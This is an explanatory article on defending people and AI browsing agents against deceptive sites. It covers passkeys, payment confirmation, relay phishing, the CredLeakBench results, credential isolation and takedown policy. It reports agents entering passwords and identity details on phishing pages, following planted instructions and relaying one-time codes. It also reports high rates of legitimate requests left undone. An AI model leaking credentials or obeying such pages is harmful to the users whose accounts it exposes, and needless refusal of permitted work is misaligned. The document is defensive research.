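Before an agent pays or reveals a secret, a separate service could fetch the same address with an ordinary browser on a home connection and compare the two pages. This check needs no cooperation from the site. In Zychlinski's test, one page would have contained documentation and the other a demand for a key.

The comparison is harder on the pages where agents do the most damage, such as a basket, a bank statement or a checkout page, because these depend on the user's login cookie. The service making the second visit sees only a login page unless it has the cookie, which would also give it access to the user's account. A second request can also use up a one-time link, such as one that confirms an email address. Public pages are safer to compare, but their advertisements, stock levels and prices vary legitimately, so a plain text comparison would raise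 constant false alarms. Software could instead check a few details, such as where a form sends its data, which file a button downloads and whether the page has a field for secret information.

Matching copies prove less than differing ones. The site may have correctly identified both visitors, including the checking service, and shown them the same page, or it may deceive everyone. Each extra copy also takes time, though a delay like PhishParrot's six seconds is tolerable before a payment.

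An agent that reads the page already open in its user's browser avoids part of the problem, because the server has sent one reply that both of them see. The user can check the same tab, although they may miss text that the page hides from people. Scripts can still change the page once they detect an agent's typing or mouse movement, so the developer should save the page as the agent saw it immediately before each important action. A copy from the first visit may not contain the text that misled the agent.

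## Logins and payments tied to the genuine site

Blocklists and detectors protect a visitor only if they identify a deceptive site in time. Some login methods work only on the genuine site's domain, so a visitor fooled by an imitation still cannot give its operator a usable login. Payment systems offer a weaker form of this protection.

### A passkey login, step by step

A passkey is a login key pair that signs only for the domain where it was registered. An authenticator, such as a phone, a security key or a password manager, holds the private key, and the site stores the public one. Passkeys follow W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard usually called WebAuthn.

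To register a passkey, a customer visits bank.example, often after logging in with a password. The bank asks the browser for a new passkey, and the customer approves with a fingerprint or PIN. The authenticator creates a key pair, files the private key under bank.example and returns the public key, which the bank stores with the account. A later login runs as follows:

1. The bank's server sends a fresh random challenge and names the domain whose passkey it wants, bank.example.
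2. The browser compares that domain with the page's own. They must be the same, or the page must be on a subdomain, such as login.bank.example.
3. The browser writes a short record containing the type of operation, the challenge and the page's origin. The page's scripts cannot choose the origin.
4. The authenticator finds the passkey filed under bank.example, asks the customer to approve, and signs.
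5. The server checks the challenge, the origin, the domain and the signature. If all are correct, it logs the customer in, typically by setting a cookie.

The signature has the form

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(a \,\|\, H(c)\big), \qquad a = H(\text{domain}) \,\|\, \text{flags} \,\|\, \text{counter}$$

where $k$ is the private key, $H$ is the hash function SHA-256 and $c$ is the browser's record from step 3. The flags show whether the customer was present and whether the authenticator verified them, for instance by fingerprint. Because every login has a new challenge, a recorded signature is useless later.

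### The same login on a lookalike domain

Suppose the customer lands on a fake site, bank-login.example. The site's operator connects to the real bank, obtains a genuine challenge and passes it to its page. The page can then ask for a passkey in two ways.

If the page requests the bank.example passkey, the comparison in step 2 fails, and the browser returns an error without contacting the authenticator. If the page requests a bank-login.example passkey instead, the browser allows the request, but the authenticator has no such key. Even if the customer then creates one, the bank has no record of it and will not accept its signatures.

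If a defective browser skipped step 2, the signed record would still name https://bank-login.example as the origin, and the bank would reject it. The operator could not edit the record without invalidating the signature. However, malware that controls the browser could write a false origin, so the scheme does not protect a compromised device.

The server's origin check also covers a gap in step 2. If an outsider takes over a forgotten subdomain, such as old.bank.example, the browser will let pages on that subdomain request the bank's passkeys. The bank's server has to detect that the login came from an origin the bank does not use.

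Companies with several domains can let one passkey work on all of them. Browsers must support at least five, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. The company publishes the list of allowed domains on the passkey's own domain, so a fraudster cannot add a lookalike to it.

### Password managers and one-time codes

A password manager also compares domains. It stores each password with the site it belongs to and offers to fill it only there, so it offers nothing on a fake site such as bank-login.example. A customer who thinks the password manager has malfunctioned can still copy the password by hand.

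A password manager is riskier if it fills in passwords without waiting for the user. *LoginTrap* (2026) cites research in which automatic filling exposed passwords without any action by the user, and other work in which browsers could release form data into hidden fields. A manager that waits for a click avoids the first problem.

One-time codes, which arrive by text message or email or come from an app, were meant to make a stolen password insufficient for logging in. They do not stop a fake site that relays them to the real one. For example, a customer types a password into bank-login.example, and the fake site's software enters it at the real bank. The bank sends the customer a code, and the customer types that into the fake page too. The software passes it on within seconds, before it expires, and keeps the login cookie that the bank sets. The bank accepts the code because nothing in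 it identifies the page where the customer typed it.

| Login method | What bank-login.example obtains | Can its operator log in at the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Password typed by hand | The password | Yes, if the bank asks for nothing else |
| Password filled by a manager | Nothing, unless the customer copies it | Only if the customer copies it |
| Password and one-time code | Both | Yes, if the software relays them in time |
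| Passkey | No signature that the bank accepts | No |

### Fallbacks and account recovery

A bank that accepts passkeys usually accepts another login method too, so an attacker can build a fake page that shows passkeys as temporarily unavailable and requests a password and a code instead.

In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter examined 50 major websites from August to October 2024 and found none that relied only on passkeys. Of the 49 that allowed login with a single factor, 15 accepted a passkey and 48 a password. Password resets also let anyone with access to a customer's email into the account at 44 of the 49 sites (89.8%), without knowing the password or having the customer's phone.

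A second factor does not always help. Suppose a site requires a password ($P$) and a code sent by text message ($S$) for access ($X$), but lets anyone with such a code reset the password:

$$X \Leftarrow P \wedge S \quad\text{and}\quad P \Leftarrow S \quad\text{together give}\quad X \Leftarrow S$$

The text message alone now gives access to the account. Wang and colleagues found this kind of weakness at 12 of the 33 sites that offered two-factor login. Their sample is small and two years old, so the proportion may have changed.

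Okta, which sells login software, describes intruders who phoned employees while posing as the IT department and sent them to phishing sites. The intruders then used the stolen credentials to register their own passkey in the victim's account. WebAuthn works as designed in this attack, since it ties a passkey to a domain and leaves the site's operator to decide who may register one. Another group, active since at least June 2026, triggers a password reset while on the phone with an employee and persuades the employee to approve it.

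Microsoft's advice, as Çelebi (2026), in *Google and Microsoft warn passkeys alone are not enough*, quotes it, is that "each account is only as secure as its weakest credential". The company has been changing Entra ID, its login service for organisations, accordingly:

- Passkeys became the default there from 1 September 2026, as ITPro reports, in a move away from text messages and voice calls.
- From November 2026 users will be able to register a passkey as their first additional login method. Previously they had to set up a method such as text messages beforehand, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra* (2026).
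- People who have lost every login method can recover their account with a government-issued ID and a face check, as Microsoft's *World Passkey Day advancing passwordless authentication* (2026) explains.

For sites that can't require a passport, Hogan Lovells' *Adversary in the middle attacks can subvert passkey protections* recommends a second set of passkeys as the safest backup and emailed login links as the most convenient. A link resists relaying because it opens a new session on the genuine site in the customer's own browser, but the account is still only as safe as the customer's email.

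Passkeys are now common. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that develops and promotes them, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its online survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled at least one passkey and 49% used them regularly where available. But 57% of the organisations surveyed still relied on phishable methods for employees' main daily login. Support is also uneven across the web. In *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), a census of the 100,000 most popular sites, business and finance sites made up 26.5% of those with passkeys and shopping sites made up 22%.

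A customer with a passkey can therefore still be phished if the site also accepts something the customer can be talked into revealing.

### Payments that name the payee

An ordinary passkey signature proves that a customer approved something at a particular site, but it has no fields for a price or recipient. The cnlab slide deck *Secure Payment Confirmation* points out that customers cannot see in detail what they are confirming, and that someone could misuse a payment approval as a login.

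Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) is an extension of WebAuthn that adds these details. It works as follows:

1. The customer registers a passkey with their bank for use in payments.
2. At checkout, the shop's page asks the browser to confirm a payment, and supplies the payee, amount, currency and card.
3. The browser displays these details in its own dialog, whose design the shop does not control.
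4. The customer approves, and the authenticator signs a record that includes the details.
5. The bank verifies the signature and compares the signed details with the payment it has been asked to make.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2022) lists the merchant's origin among the signed information. If a fake shop shows a price of $86 but requests $860, the browser's dialog will show $860. If the shop instead tries to use the customer's approval to buy gift cards elsewhere, the signed merchant and amount will not match that purchase, and the bank can refuse it.

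By design, SPC lacks one protection that a passkey login has. When a customer has registered a passkey with a bank, only the bank's pages can request a login signature from it, but any shop can request a payment approval, according to a white paper by the FIDO Alliance. A deceptive shop can therefore bring up the dialog as easily as an honest one. The customer's only protections are reading the dialog and the bank's comparison afterwards.

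Chrome supports SPC, but the specification was still a draft in August 2025, according to cnlab. The draft also provides for keys bound to one browser on one device. Many passkeys are synchronised between a customer's devices, so a bank may want such a key as evidence that the approval came from a device it has seen before.

### Capped and single-merchant card numbers

A bank can also limit what a shop may do with a card. It issues a substitute number linked to the customer's real account, with rules such as "only this merchant", "one payment" or "no more than $100", and declines any charge that breaks them. The customer can safely type this number into a page without being sure the site is genuine, because a thief who obtains it can do little with it.

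Such a rule would help with the online course that had a hidden monthly membership. A card number valid for one payment would cover the course and block every later charge, although the seller might still claim the buyer owed the money.

A card number restricted to one shop and a spending limit would not help with the fake ALDI shop. A customer who believed the offer would create a number for that shop with a limit just above $86.53, and the shop would charge exactly $86.53. With SPC, the dialog would show the correct amount and payee, and the deceived customer would approve the payment, though a careful reader might notice that the payee was not ALDI. In both cases the customer has authorised a payment to someone who will not deliver, and whether they recover the money depends on refund rules.

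### Four ways an agent can log in

Passkeys protect a web-browsing agent much as they protect a person. The browser checks the site's domain against the passkey's and records the site's origin in the data to be signed, so an agent that mistakes bank-login.example for the bank cannot obtain a usable signature there, however persuasive the page. Passkeys can be inconvenient for agents, though, because W3C requires authenticators to ensure that the user consents to every operation, and an agent working overnight has nobody to touch the fingerprint reader. Developers therefore often give agents another way to log in.

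| How the agent logs in | What a deceptive page can get from the agent | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Types a password it can read | The password | The agent can type it anywhere |
| A password manager fills it unseen | Nothing, if the manager compares domains | The agent can still misuse the account once logged in |
| Uses a session the user has left open | No password and no cookie | The agent can act in the account without a further login |
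| Reads one-time codes from email | Codes and reset links | The mailbox opens many other accounts |

Putting a password in the agent's instructions is the weakest arrangement, because only the model's judgement prevents the agent from entering it on the wrong page. An open session is safer against lookalike sites, since the browser sends a bank's cookie only to that bank. However, it offers no protection if the agent follows instructions on another page to visit the bank and make a transfer.

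Giving an agent access to email deserves more caution than it usually gets. The agent can then complete two-factor logins alone, but if it also has the password, the second factor is no longer a separate check. Figures from Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent that can read a mailbox could reset the password at about nine in ten of the single-factor sites they tested. A deceptive page could also ask such an agent to "enter the code we just sent you", using the same relay attack that works on people.

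Before filling in anything, an agent must also judge whether its task requires a login at all. *LoginTrap* describes this as an earlier decision than the one password managers face. If a user asks for a summary of a public article and the page requires an account, a safe agent would question that requirement before looking for a password.

### How often agents give passwords away

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents can read the credentials. The tests ran in a closed simulator with pages from 15 invented services, including banks, shops and health providers. The agents received page text, addresses and form fields, and could open pages, submit forms and, in some tests, reply to emails.

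Each phishing page carried one of eight clues. Six concerned the domain or the brand, such as a misspelling, a different ending (.invalid for .example), a Cyrillic-style substitute letter or a bare network address. The other two were a certificate warning and an unencrypted connection to the correct host. Each phishing case was paired with a legitimate one, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

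In the "directed" test, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the "autonomous" test, the user asked the agent to sort an inbox in which one message requested account details. The researchers counted a leak whenever the simulator recorded any of the user's stored data reaching the phishing page, regardless of what the agent reported.

| Model | Leaks when told to log in | Legitimate logins left undone | Leaks when sorting an inbox | Legitimate requests left undone |
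|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

A seventh model, the small, older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 76.7% of directed cases. Agents that submitted a login also tended to fill in the "verification" page that followed, which asked for identity and financial details.

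The leak rate in the directed test was by far the highest when the site was genuine but the connection was unencrypted, at 87.5% for Sonnet 5 and 90.6% for Opus 4.8. This is a real hazard because someone on the network could read the password. Excluding these cases lowers the average leak rate to about 10% for Sonnet 5 and 23% for Opus 4.8.

The services were also fictional, so no model could know from its training that kestrel-credit.example is genuine and kestrel-credit.invalid is not. The researchers tested what happens when someone supplies the genuine domain:

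| Model | No guidance | General advice to act safely | Genuine domain and an instruction to compare | Tool that checks the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 23.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 53.6% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 59.4% | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 70.3% | 22.4% | 18.8% |

General advice had little effect. Giving models the genuine domain and telling them to compare it with the site's domain sharply reduced leaks, and most models also completed more legitimate logins. For GPT-5-mini, the share of legitimate logins it failed to complete fell from 25% to 1.6%.

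Sonnet 5's leak rate of 12.5% is one case in eight. Since there were eight equally common clues, this is the rate we would expect if it leaked in every unencrypted case and in no others. Ahmed and colleagues do not report the results in enough detail to confirm this, but they note that unencrypted pages passed the domain comparison. If the inference is right, the best models can reliably compare two domains once they have both.

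Asking the agent to check the address first also reduced leaks. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but it left 46.9% of legitimate logins unfinished. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell from 56.2% to 18.8% without it abandoning any legitimate logins.

A third test examined whether agents could finish the job safely. The phishing email concerned a task that was really pending, and the genuine address was available in the user's stored data or an older email. GPT-5-mini did best, logging in at the genuine site without a leak in 27.7% of 672 cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked and never logged in, but it referred the matter to the user in 722 of the 768 cases in the full set. Many users would prefer this to an agent that enters passwords unasked. The unfinished requests in the inbox test, though common, are likewise not necessarily failures, because nobody had told those agents to log in.

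### Keeping the password from the model

Password managers already perform the comparison that helped most in CredLeakBench, using ordinary code rather than a model that could be deceived. In a safer design, the agent asks to log in, and separate software compares the page's origin with the stored one. If they match over an encrypted connection, the software fills in the password and tells the agent only that it has done so. A lookalike site therefore doesn't receive the password, even if the agent believes the site is genuine.

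Some products work roughly this way. In October 2025, the password-manager company 1Password announced a feature that asks the user to approve a login and then fills the password into the agent's browser without showing it to the model. Browser Use can give the model a placeholder and swap in the real password only on domains the developer has listed. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can hand the browser to the user, who types the password while the model has no view of the browser. CredLeakBench tested none of these arrangements, so its leak rates do not apply to them.

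A separate AI agent for passwords is a weaker substitute for logins tied to the genuine site. The system in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) includes a "credential manager", a model instructed to fill in passwords and never reveal them, even in encoded form. The model can still read the passwords, so their safety depends entirely on it following those instructions. It is also not instructed to check the domain before filling them in.

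Software that hides passwords from an agent must also keep the page from revealing them. Many login forms have a button that displays the password, and a screenshot taken while it is visible would pass it to the model. The software can avoid this by withholding the page from the agent after filling the form until the next page loads. It also needs to protect other sensitive data, since an agent that cannot read the password may still type the user's date of birth or a one-time code into a fake form.

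A deceptive site can even use a genuine login, for example by sending the agent to Google's real login page and asking for permission to read the user's mail. The domain is correct and the passkey works, but the agent then gives a fraudster access to the mail. As with the fake shop's payment, the login system confirms who is approving the request but not whether the recipient is trustworthy.

A developer can keep the user's main card number away from the model and have the bank issue a restricted number once the user has approved a merchant and an amount. The only card number the agent can then leak is one with a small limit. Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) requires the user's approval at the time of payment, so it suits agents that shop while the user is nearby. Purchases made in the user's absence need a record of what the user authorised beforehand, and several companies are developing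 signed mandates to provide one.

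## Tracing and removing deceptive sites after harm

A customer who pays the fake ALDI shop has approved the payment, so neither a passkey nor a capped card number will stop it. The remaining tasks are to remove the site, find its operator and recover the money. Different organisations do these tasks, and one can succeed while the others fail. A registrar, the company that sold the site's domain name, can suspend the domain without learning who bought it. A bank can refund the customer even if the police never identify a suspect.

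### From report to refund

| Step | Who can act | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The victim, their bank, the imitated brand or a security company | Victims may not notice the fraud for weeks, or may not know whom to tell |
| Evidence capture | Anyone who saw the page, or a scanner that gets past cloaking | A copy of the deceptive page and its full address |
| Identification | The registrar, host, payment processor and advertising company, which each hold part of the customer's record | A real name, since public registration data is mostly redacted and the customer may have lied |
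| Takedown | The host, which can delete a page, or the registrar, which can suspend a domain | A way to remove the page without harming honest users of the same domain |
| Prosecution or civil suit | Prosecutors, the imitated brand or the victims | A named defendant within a court's reach |
| Refund | The victim's bank, the card company or the seller | A rule that covers the payment, or money that is still in the account |

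For the fake ALDI shop, an investigator would start with the two domains. A public directory lists each domain's registrar, and the site's network address usually identifies the hosting company or a content delivery service that relays its traffic. To trace the money, the investigator needs the merchant name on a victim's card statement or the account number on a bank transfer. That account may belong to a mule, someone who has lent or sold it to the fraudsters or been tricked into forwarding money. The mule may know nothing about the website, and the money has often left the account before anyone inquires.

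A poor first report of a deceptive site can stall the investigation and removal that should follow. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) holds contracts with the registrars that sell names under .com, .shop and other generic endings. ICANN's *Advisory* on those contracts gives examples of useful evidence, such as the page's complete address and a screenshot showing which institution the page imitates. A domain name alone may not help much, because the site's front page can be empty or harmless. The registrar must still investigate an incomplete report, and should consider what it can reasonably see for itself, such as activity in the customer's account.

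### Who can remove what

The right way to remove a page depends on how the fraudster obtained the domain. If the fraudster registered it, the registrar can suspend the whole domain without harming anyone else. In one of ICANN's examples, a new customer registered a domain five days before it was reported, and the site contains only a copy of a bank's login page. The registrar suspends the domain within two business days.

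Suspension does more harm if the fraudster has broken into an honest site, which investigators call a compromised domain. In ICANN's second example, a car dealership chain uses a three-year-old domain for its email and its franchisees' sites, and the phishing page is on one franchisee's subdomain. Registrars can act only on the whole domain, so suspending it would cut off the email and every other franchisee's site. The registrar instead tells the owner to remove the page by a deadline.

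Free website builders raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because thousands of customers share the builder's domain and only the builder can delete one customer's page. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*, Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2022) found and reported more than 31,400 phishing addresses on 17 such services in 2022 and 2023. Some services removed the pages, but several others were slow or did not remove them at all.

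### Delays counted from registration

The most detailed recent study of what happens to phishing domains is by Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*. They analysed 690,502 domains from phishing blocklists, most of them from APWG, between July 2021 and October 2024, and found registration dates for 76% of them. They classed a domain as maliciously registered if it passed any of four tests:

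- it contained the name of a much-imitated brand;
- it was a misspelling or variation of such a name;
- it contained no English word;
- someone had registered it at the same moment, and through the same registrar, as similar names.

About 66% of the domains passed at least one test. The researchers classed the rest as compromised.

The median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days for the maliciously registered domains and 86 days for the compromised ones. These figures do not show how long the pages deceived people before anyone noticed, because each delay has two parts:

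$$t_{\text{detected}} - t_{\text{registered}} = (t_{\text{attack}} - t_{\text{registered}}) + (t_{\text{detected}} - t_{\text{attack}})$$

The study measures the time from a domain's registration to its blocklisting, but visitors are at risk only after the phishing page appears. Suppose a bakery registers a domain in 2019, an intruder adds a phishing page in 2024, and a blocklist includes it six hours later. The measured delay would be about five years, although visitors were at risk for six hours. Registration is a better starting point for domains that fraudsters buy themselves, although they may leave a domain unused for weeks so that it no longer looks new.

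The median delay was 1.4 days for domains that imitated the US Postal Service and 440 days for those that imitated Microsoft. The Microsoft figure is probably so high because many of the phishing pages were on old domains that belonged to someone else, not because the pages ran for over a year before anyone noticed.

The distortion is even larger for free hosting, which Lim and colleagues mostly left out. Saha Roy and colleagues found that the domains behind the free-hosted phishing pages they studied had a median age of 13.7 years, compared with 71 days for domains on which phishers ran their own sites.

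There is also reason to doubt the "compromised" label. The median age of these domains when a blocklist listed them was 86 days, so half were less than three months old. Of those used against customers of Ozon, a Russian online shop, 54% ended in .tk, a suffix under which anyone could register a domain for free until early 2023. Hacked legitimate sites are unlikely to be so concentrated there. Fraudsters probably registered many of these domains themselves, under names that none of the four tests flagged. The researchers checked a sample of 1,000 domains by hand, but only from the maliciously registered group.

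*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) instead measures the time from a domain's registration to its first appearance on the scanning service VirusTotal. The median was 60 days across about 1.16 million attack domains. About 7% appeared within a day and 30% within a week, so a rule that treated every domain under a week old as suspicious would miss about 70% of them.

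### How long sites survive detection

Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection. Domains that misspelled a brand name lasted longest, at 23 days, followed by those that contained a brand name, at 19.9 days, and random-looking ones, at 14.8 days. The researchers took the end date from registries' published lists of active domains. This method misses cases where a host deleted the page but the domain stayed active, so 11.5 days is better read as an upper limit on how long victims could reach the page.

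Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) found much shorter times in *INFERMAL*, a project that ICANN coordinated. The 768 phishing domains they reported to 22 registrars stayed up for 70 minutes on average, and those they did not report stayed up for 61 minutes. They studied only domains that registrars or registries had disabled within a month, so their averages leave out sites that nobody removed. The median of 5.46 hours that Lee and colleagues measured, described earlier, comes from monitoring the pages directly and is probably the best guide to a typical case.

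The researchers' reports seem to have made no difference, but every domain in the experiment was already on a public phishing feed. Registrars may subscribe to those feeds, or other people may have complained at the same time. An extra report about a known site adds little, but that does not mean reporting is useless, because someone has to make the first report.

### ICANN's 2024 contract amendments

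Until April 2024, registrars had to investigate abuse complaints, but their contracts did not clearly require them to stop the abuse. Now a registrar with "actionable evidence" that a domain is being used for DNS abuse must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt it. Registries, which run top-level domains such as .shop, must either act themselves or pass the evidence to the registrar. ICANN sets no fixed deadline and judges whether a response was prompt from the circumstances of each case. Its examples include responses within two or three business days, but those timeframes are not binding.

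DNS abuse covers phishing, malware, networks of hijacked computers, the diversion of visitors to false addresses, and spam that spreads any of these. A copy of a bank's login page clearly qualifies, but a shop with an invented name that takes payment and ships nothing is harder to classify as DNS abuse because it imitates nobody. Registrars also have an older duty to investigate reports of other abuse. According to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026), ICANN issued a breach notice in January 2026 to a registrar that had failed to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains allegedly tied to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. The amendments do not cover national endings such as .au.

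Between April 2024 and December 2025, ICANN opened 463 investigations under the new duty and issued four formal breach notices. By April 2026 the number of investigations had reached nearly 530, and they had contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. Lim and colleagues counted far more maliciously registered phishing domains, roughly 455,000 in 39 months. But ICANN investigates registrars that may have failed in their duty, so its figure leaves out domains that registrars suspended without an ICANN investigation. ICANN's board has warned that enforcement counts alone cannot measure the effect of the amendments.

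Few complaints to ICANN reach a registrar. In the year to June 2026, ICANN closed 97% of abuse complaints as invalid (ICANN, 2026). The share is still about 95% without May, an unusual month in which ICANN closed 6,000 invalid complaints. ICANN checks whether a complaint concerns something its contracts cover, not whether the reported site is honest, so a site may still be deceptive when the complaint about it is closed as invalid.

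Governments want registrars to do more about abusive domains. ICANN GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a June 2026 briefing for the committee that represents governments at ICANN, describes work on a rule that would require registrars to check a customer's other domains once one is found to be abusive. This would help against fraudsters who buy names in bulk and keep spares, and registrars could do it from their own records without disclosing anyone's identity. The working group aims to publish a first report by February 2027. The briefing also lists abuse of subdomains, the kind free website builders provide, as a gap in regulation.

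### Registration data in the European Union

Anyone could once look up the name and contact details of a domain's owner. *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (webhosting.today, 2026) describes how registrars hid most of these details after the EU's data protection law took effect, and how police, brand owners and researchers lost a source they had used for decades. Article 28 of the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive restores some access by requiring registries and registrars to keep accurate data, verify it, publish the parts that are not personal, and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours.

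The reply to a data request may be a refusal. DNS Research Federation's *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance* summarises guidance under which a refusal should come with reasons, and countries may add a 24-hour route for emergencies such as a threat to life. Even 24 hours is longer than many phishing pages last, so the data is more useful for building a case or linking one fraudster's domains than for protecting the next visitor.

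The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due in October 2024 but are arriving at different times. Germany's has applied since 6 December 2025, according to CircleID's *NIS2 act now practical solution for Article 28 successfully established*, and Austria's was due to take effect on 1 October 2026, according to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*. The laws also differ in substance. SIDN's *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* points out that the article does not specify who must verify the data, which data, or how. People entitled to data in another EU country will not automatically qualify in Denmark, according to the Danish registry Punktum dk, so an investigator in Madrid looking into a Danish domain may have to establish that right again.

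Verified contact data can still be useless for finding a person, because anyone can open an email account under a false name. Of the 31 registrars that Nosyk and colleagues tested, 26 sent a confirmation email, but only six checked that a phone number worked. Two registrars refused names that combined a famous brand with words like "login". Another responded to a name of the form facebook-login-page with an automatic suggestion that it would suit an official Facebook login site.

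Verification may do more good by making registration slower and more difficult. Nosyk and colleagues compared 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending, and found 70% fewer malicious registrations where the registrar validated an email address or phone number before the sale. ICANN's contracts give registrars 15 days to verify contact details, by which time a phishing site may have come and gone.

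### Refunds in the United Kingdom

A refund scheme can help victims even if nobody finds the fraudster. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund up to £85,000 to victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into making a bank transfer. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mule accounts among its customers.

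The published results appear to contradict one another, largely because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Losses | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator, PSR | Claims within the scheme, closed by March 2026 | Not comparable | 88% (£316m) |
| Frontier Economics, an independent evaluator | Transfers over the UK's Faster Payments system, by date of payment | Down about 21%, or £73m a year | 65%, up from 54% |
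| UK Finance, the banks' trade body | All APP fraud, by the date the bank closed the case | Up 19% in 2025, to £576.4m | 61% |

The first row comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), the second from Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), and the third from a Reuters report by Seers. UK Finance's total includes international transfers and business payments, which the scheme does not cover. If fraudsters moved from domestic transfers to uncovered ones, Frontier's figure would fall and UK Finance's would rise. In *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, Frontier Economics accepts that this may have happened, but judges that the fall in fraud probably outweighed both the shift and the cost to payment firms.

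UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that reimbursement matters but isn't stopping the fraud, and asks for tougher duties on social media companies. UK Finance's members pay for the refunds, so they have an interest in shifting the burden to others. But they have a point about where the fraud starts. A bank sees only the transfer, while the company that sold the advertisement may have seen the page it linked to.

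Of about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, 301,500 (69%) were within the scheme's scope. Payment firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had taken too little care. In a survey for PSR (2025), about half of the victims who had received no refund had not tried to get one, mostly because they did not know they could. People who pay a fake shop by card or send cryptocurrency have to rely on other rules, and there may be none that help with cryptocurrency.

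### The case of Freenom

Legal action works best as a test of deterrence if someone counted the abuse before and after it. Freenom provides such a case. It did not run phishing sites, but it gave away domains under .tk, .ml and three other national endings, and phishers used them heavily. Meta sued the company, and in early 2023 Freenom stopped offering free registrations. These are the maliciously registered phishing domains that Lim and colleagues found under several endings:

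| Ending | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (to October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .tk (Freenom) | 10,931 | 1,802 | 52 |
| .ml (Freenom) | 8,868 | 526 | 5 |
| .top | 12,792 | 19,519 | 18,968 |
| .shop | 2,790 | 5,905 | 11,081 |
| .cn | 9,234 | 2,045 | 7,060 |
| Ten most-used endings together | 118,647 | 85,144 | 72,346 |

Phishing under Freenom's .tk and .ml domains almost disappeared. Some of it seems to have moved to .top and .shop, whose growth in 2023 equalled a little over half of that decline. Lim and colleagues also see a move to .cn in 2024, but this is doubtful because their own counts for .cn were higher in 2022, when Freenom's domains were still free.

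The number of phishing domains across the ten endings fell by 28% in 2023. This is encouraging, but Freenom accounts for only about half of the fall. Phishing itself may not have fallen as much, because fraudsters who switch to a free website builder no longer need their own domain and drop out of this count. Meta's lawsuit closed one source of free domains without identifying any phishers, because Meta could sue Freenom, a known company with something to lose.

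### When tracing deters

A simple calculation shows why removing sites quickly may not discourage the people who build them. If a site stays up for $T$ hours, deceives $\lambda$ people an hour and takes $v$ from each, and costs $c$ to set up, the operator's profit is

$$\lambda T v - c$$

If the domain and hosting cost $5 and one customer an hour pays the fake ALDI shop's price of $86.53, about three and a half minutes of average revenue covers the cost. Advertising would raise the cost considerably, but many operators would still make a profit if the site were taken down after an hour. This fits Nosyk and colleagues' finding that registrars that removed sites faster did not attract noticeably fewer malicious registrations. Fast removal still protects people who would otherwise have been defrauded later.

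The threat of punishment adds an expected cost to running a deceptive site, roughly the chance that someone identifies the operator and a court can reach them, multiplied by what the court can take. Both can be substantial for a seller with a registered company, a payment account and a brand to protect. For example, the operator of the online course with the hidden monthly membership must keep a payment account open for months to collect the fees. A payment processor can freeze that account, and each monthly charge gives the customer another chance to notice the membership.

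Neither tracing nor removal is a substantial threat to someone who uses a false name and a mule account and abandons each site within a day. Investigators may also easily identify an operator abroad but have no way to reach them. Interisle, a consulting firm that studies domain abuse, linked about 100,000 registrations under a single domain ending to FUNNULL, a criminal gang that supported scam operations across Southeast Asia. Identifying the gang helps registrars and banks refuse its business, but only a cooperative government can arrest its members. Even a conviction may not return victims' money if they paid by an irreversible method.

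Pressure on intermediaries is more promising for sites of this kind. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* found that the top ten registrars handled 59% of the attack domains in its dataset, and Interisle found one registrar at which 88% of registrations were malicious. These companies can be located and have contracts they can lose. They also earn money from fraudsters, who buy in bulk and return to buy more.

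Nosyk and colleagues' comparison suggests that some sales practices are linked to malicious registrations. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more of them, but a regular price one dollar lower with only about 7% more. Registrars that let software open accounts or buy domains had about five times as many. These are correlations, and some are unlikely to be causal. For instance, registrars that gave away certificates had 81% fewer malicious domains, although a free certificate is unlikely to deter phishers. A causal link is more plausible for discounts and automated purchasing, because both help someone who needs hundreds of disposable domains.

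### Reports and evidence when an agent was deceived

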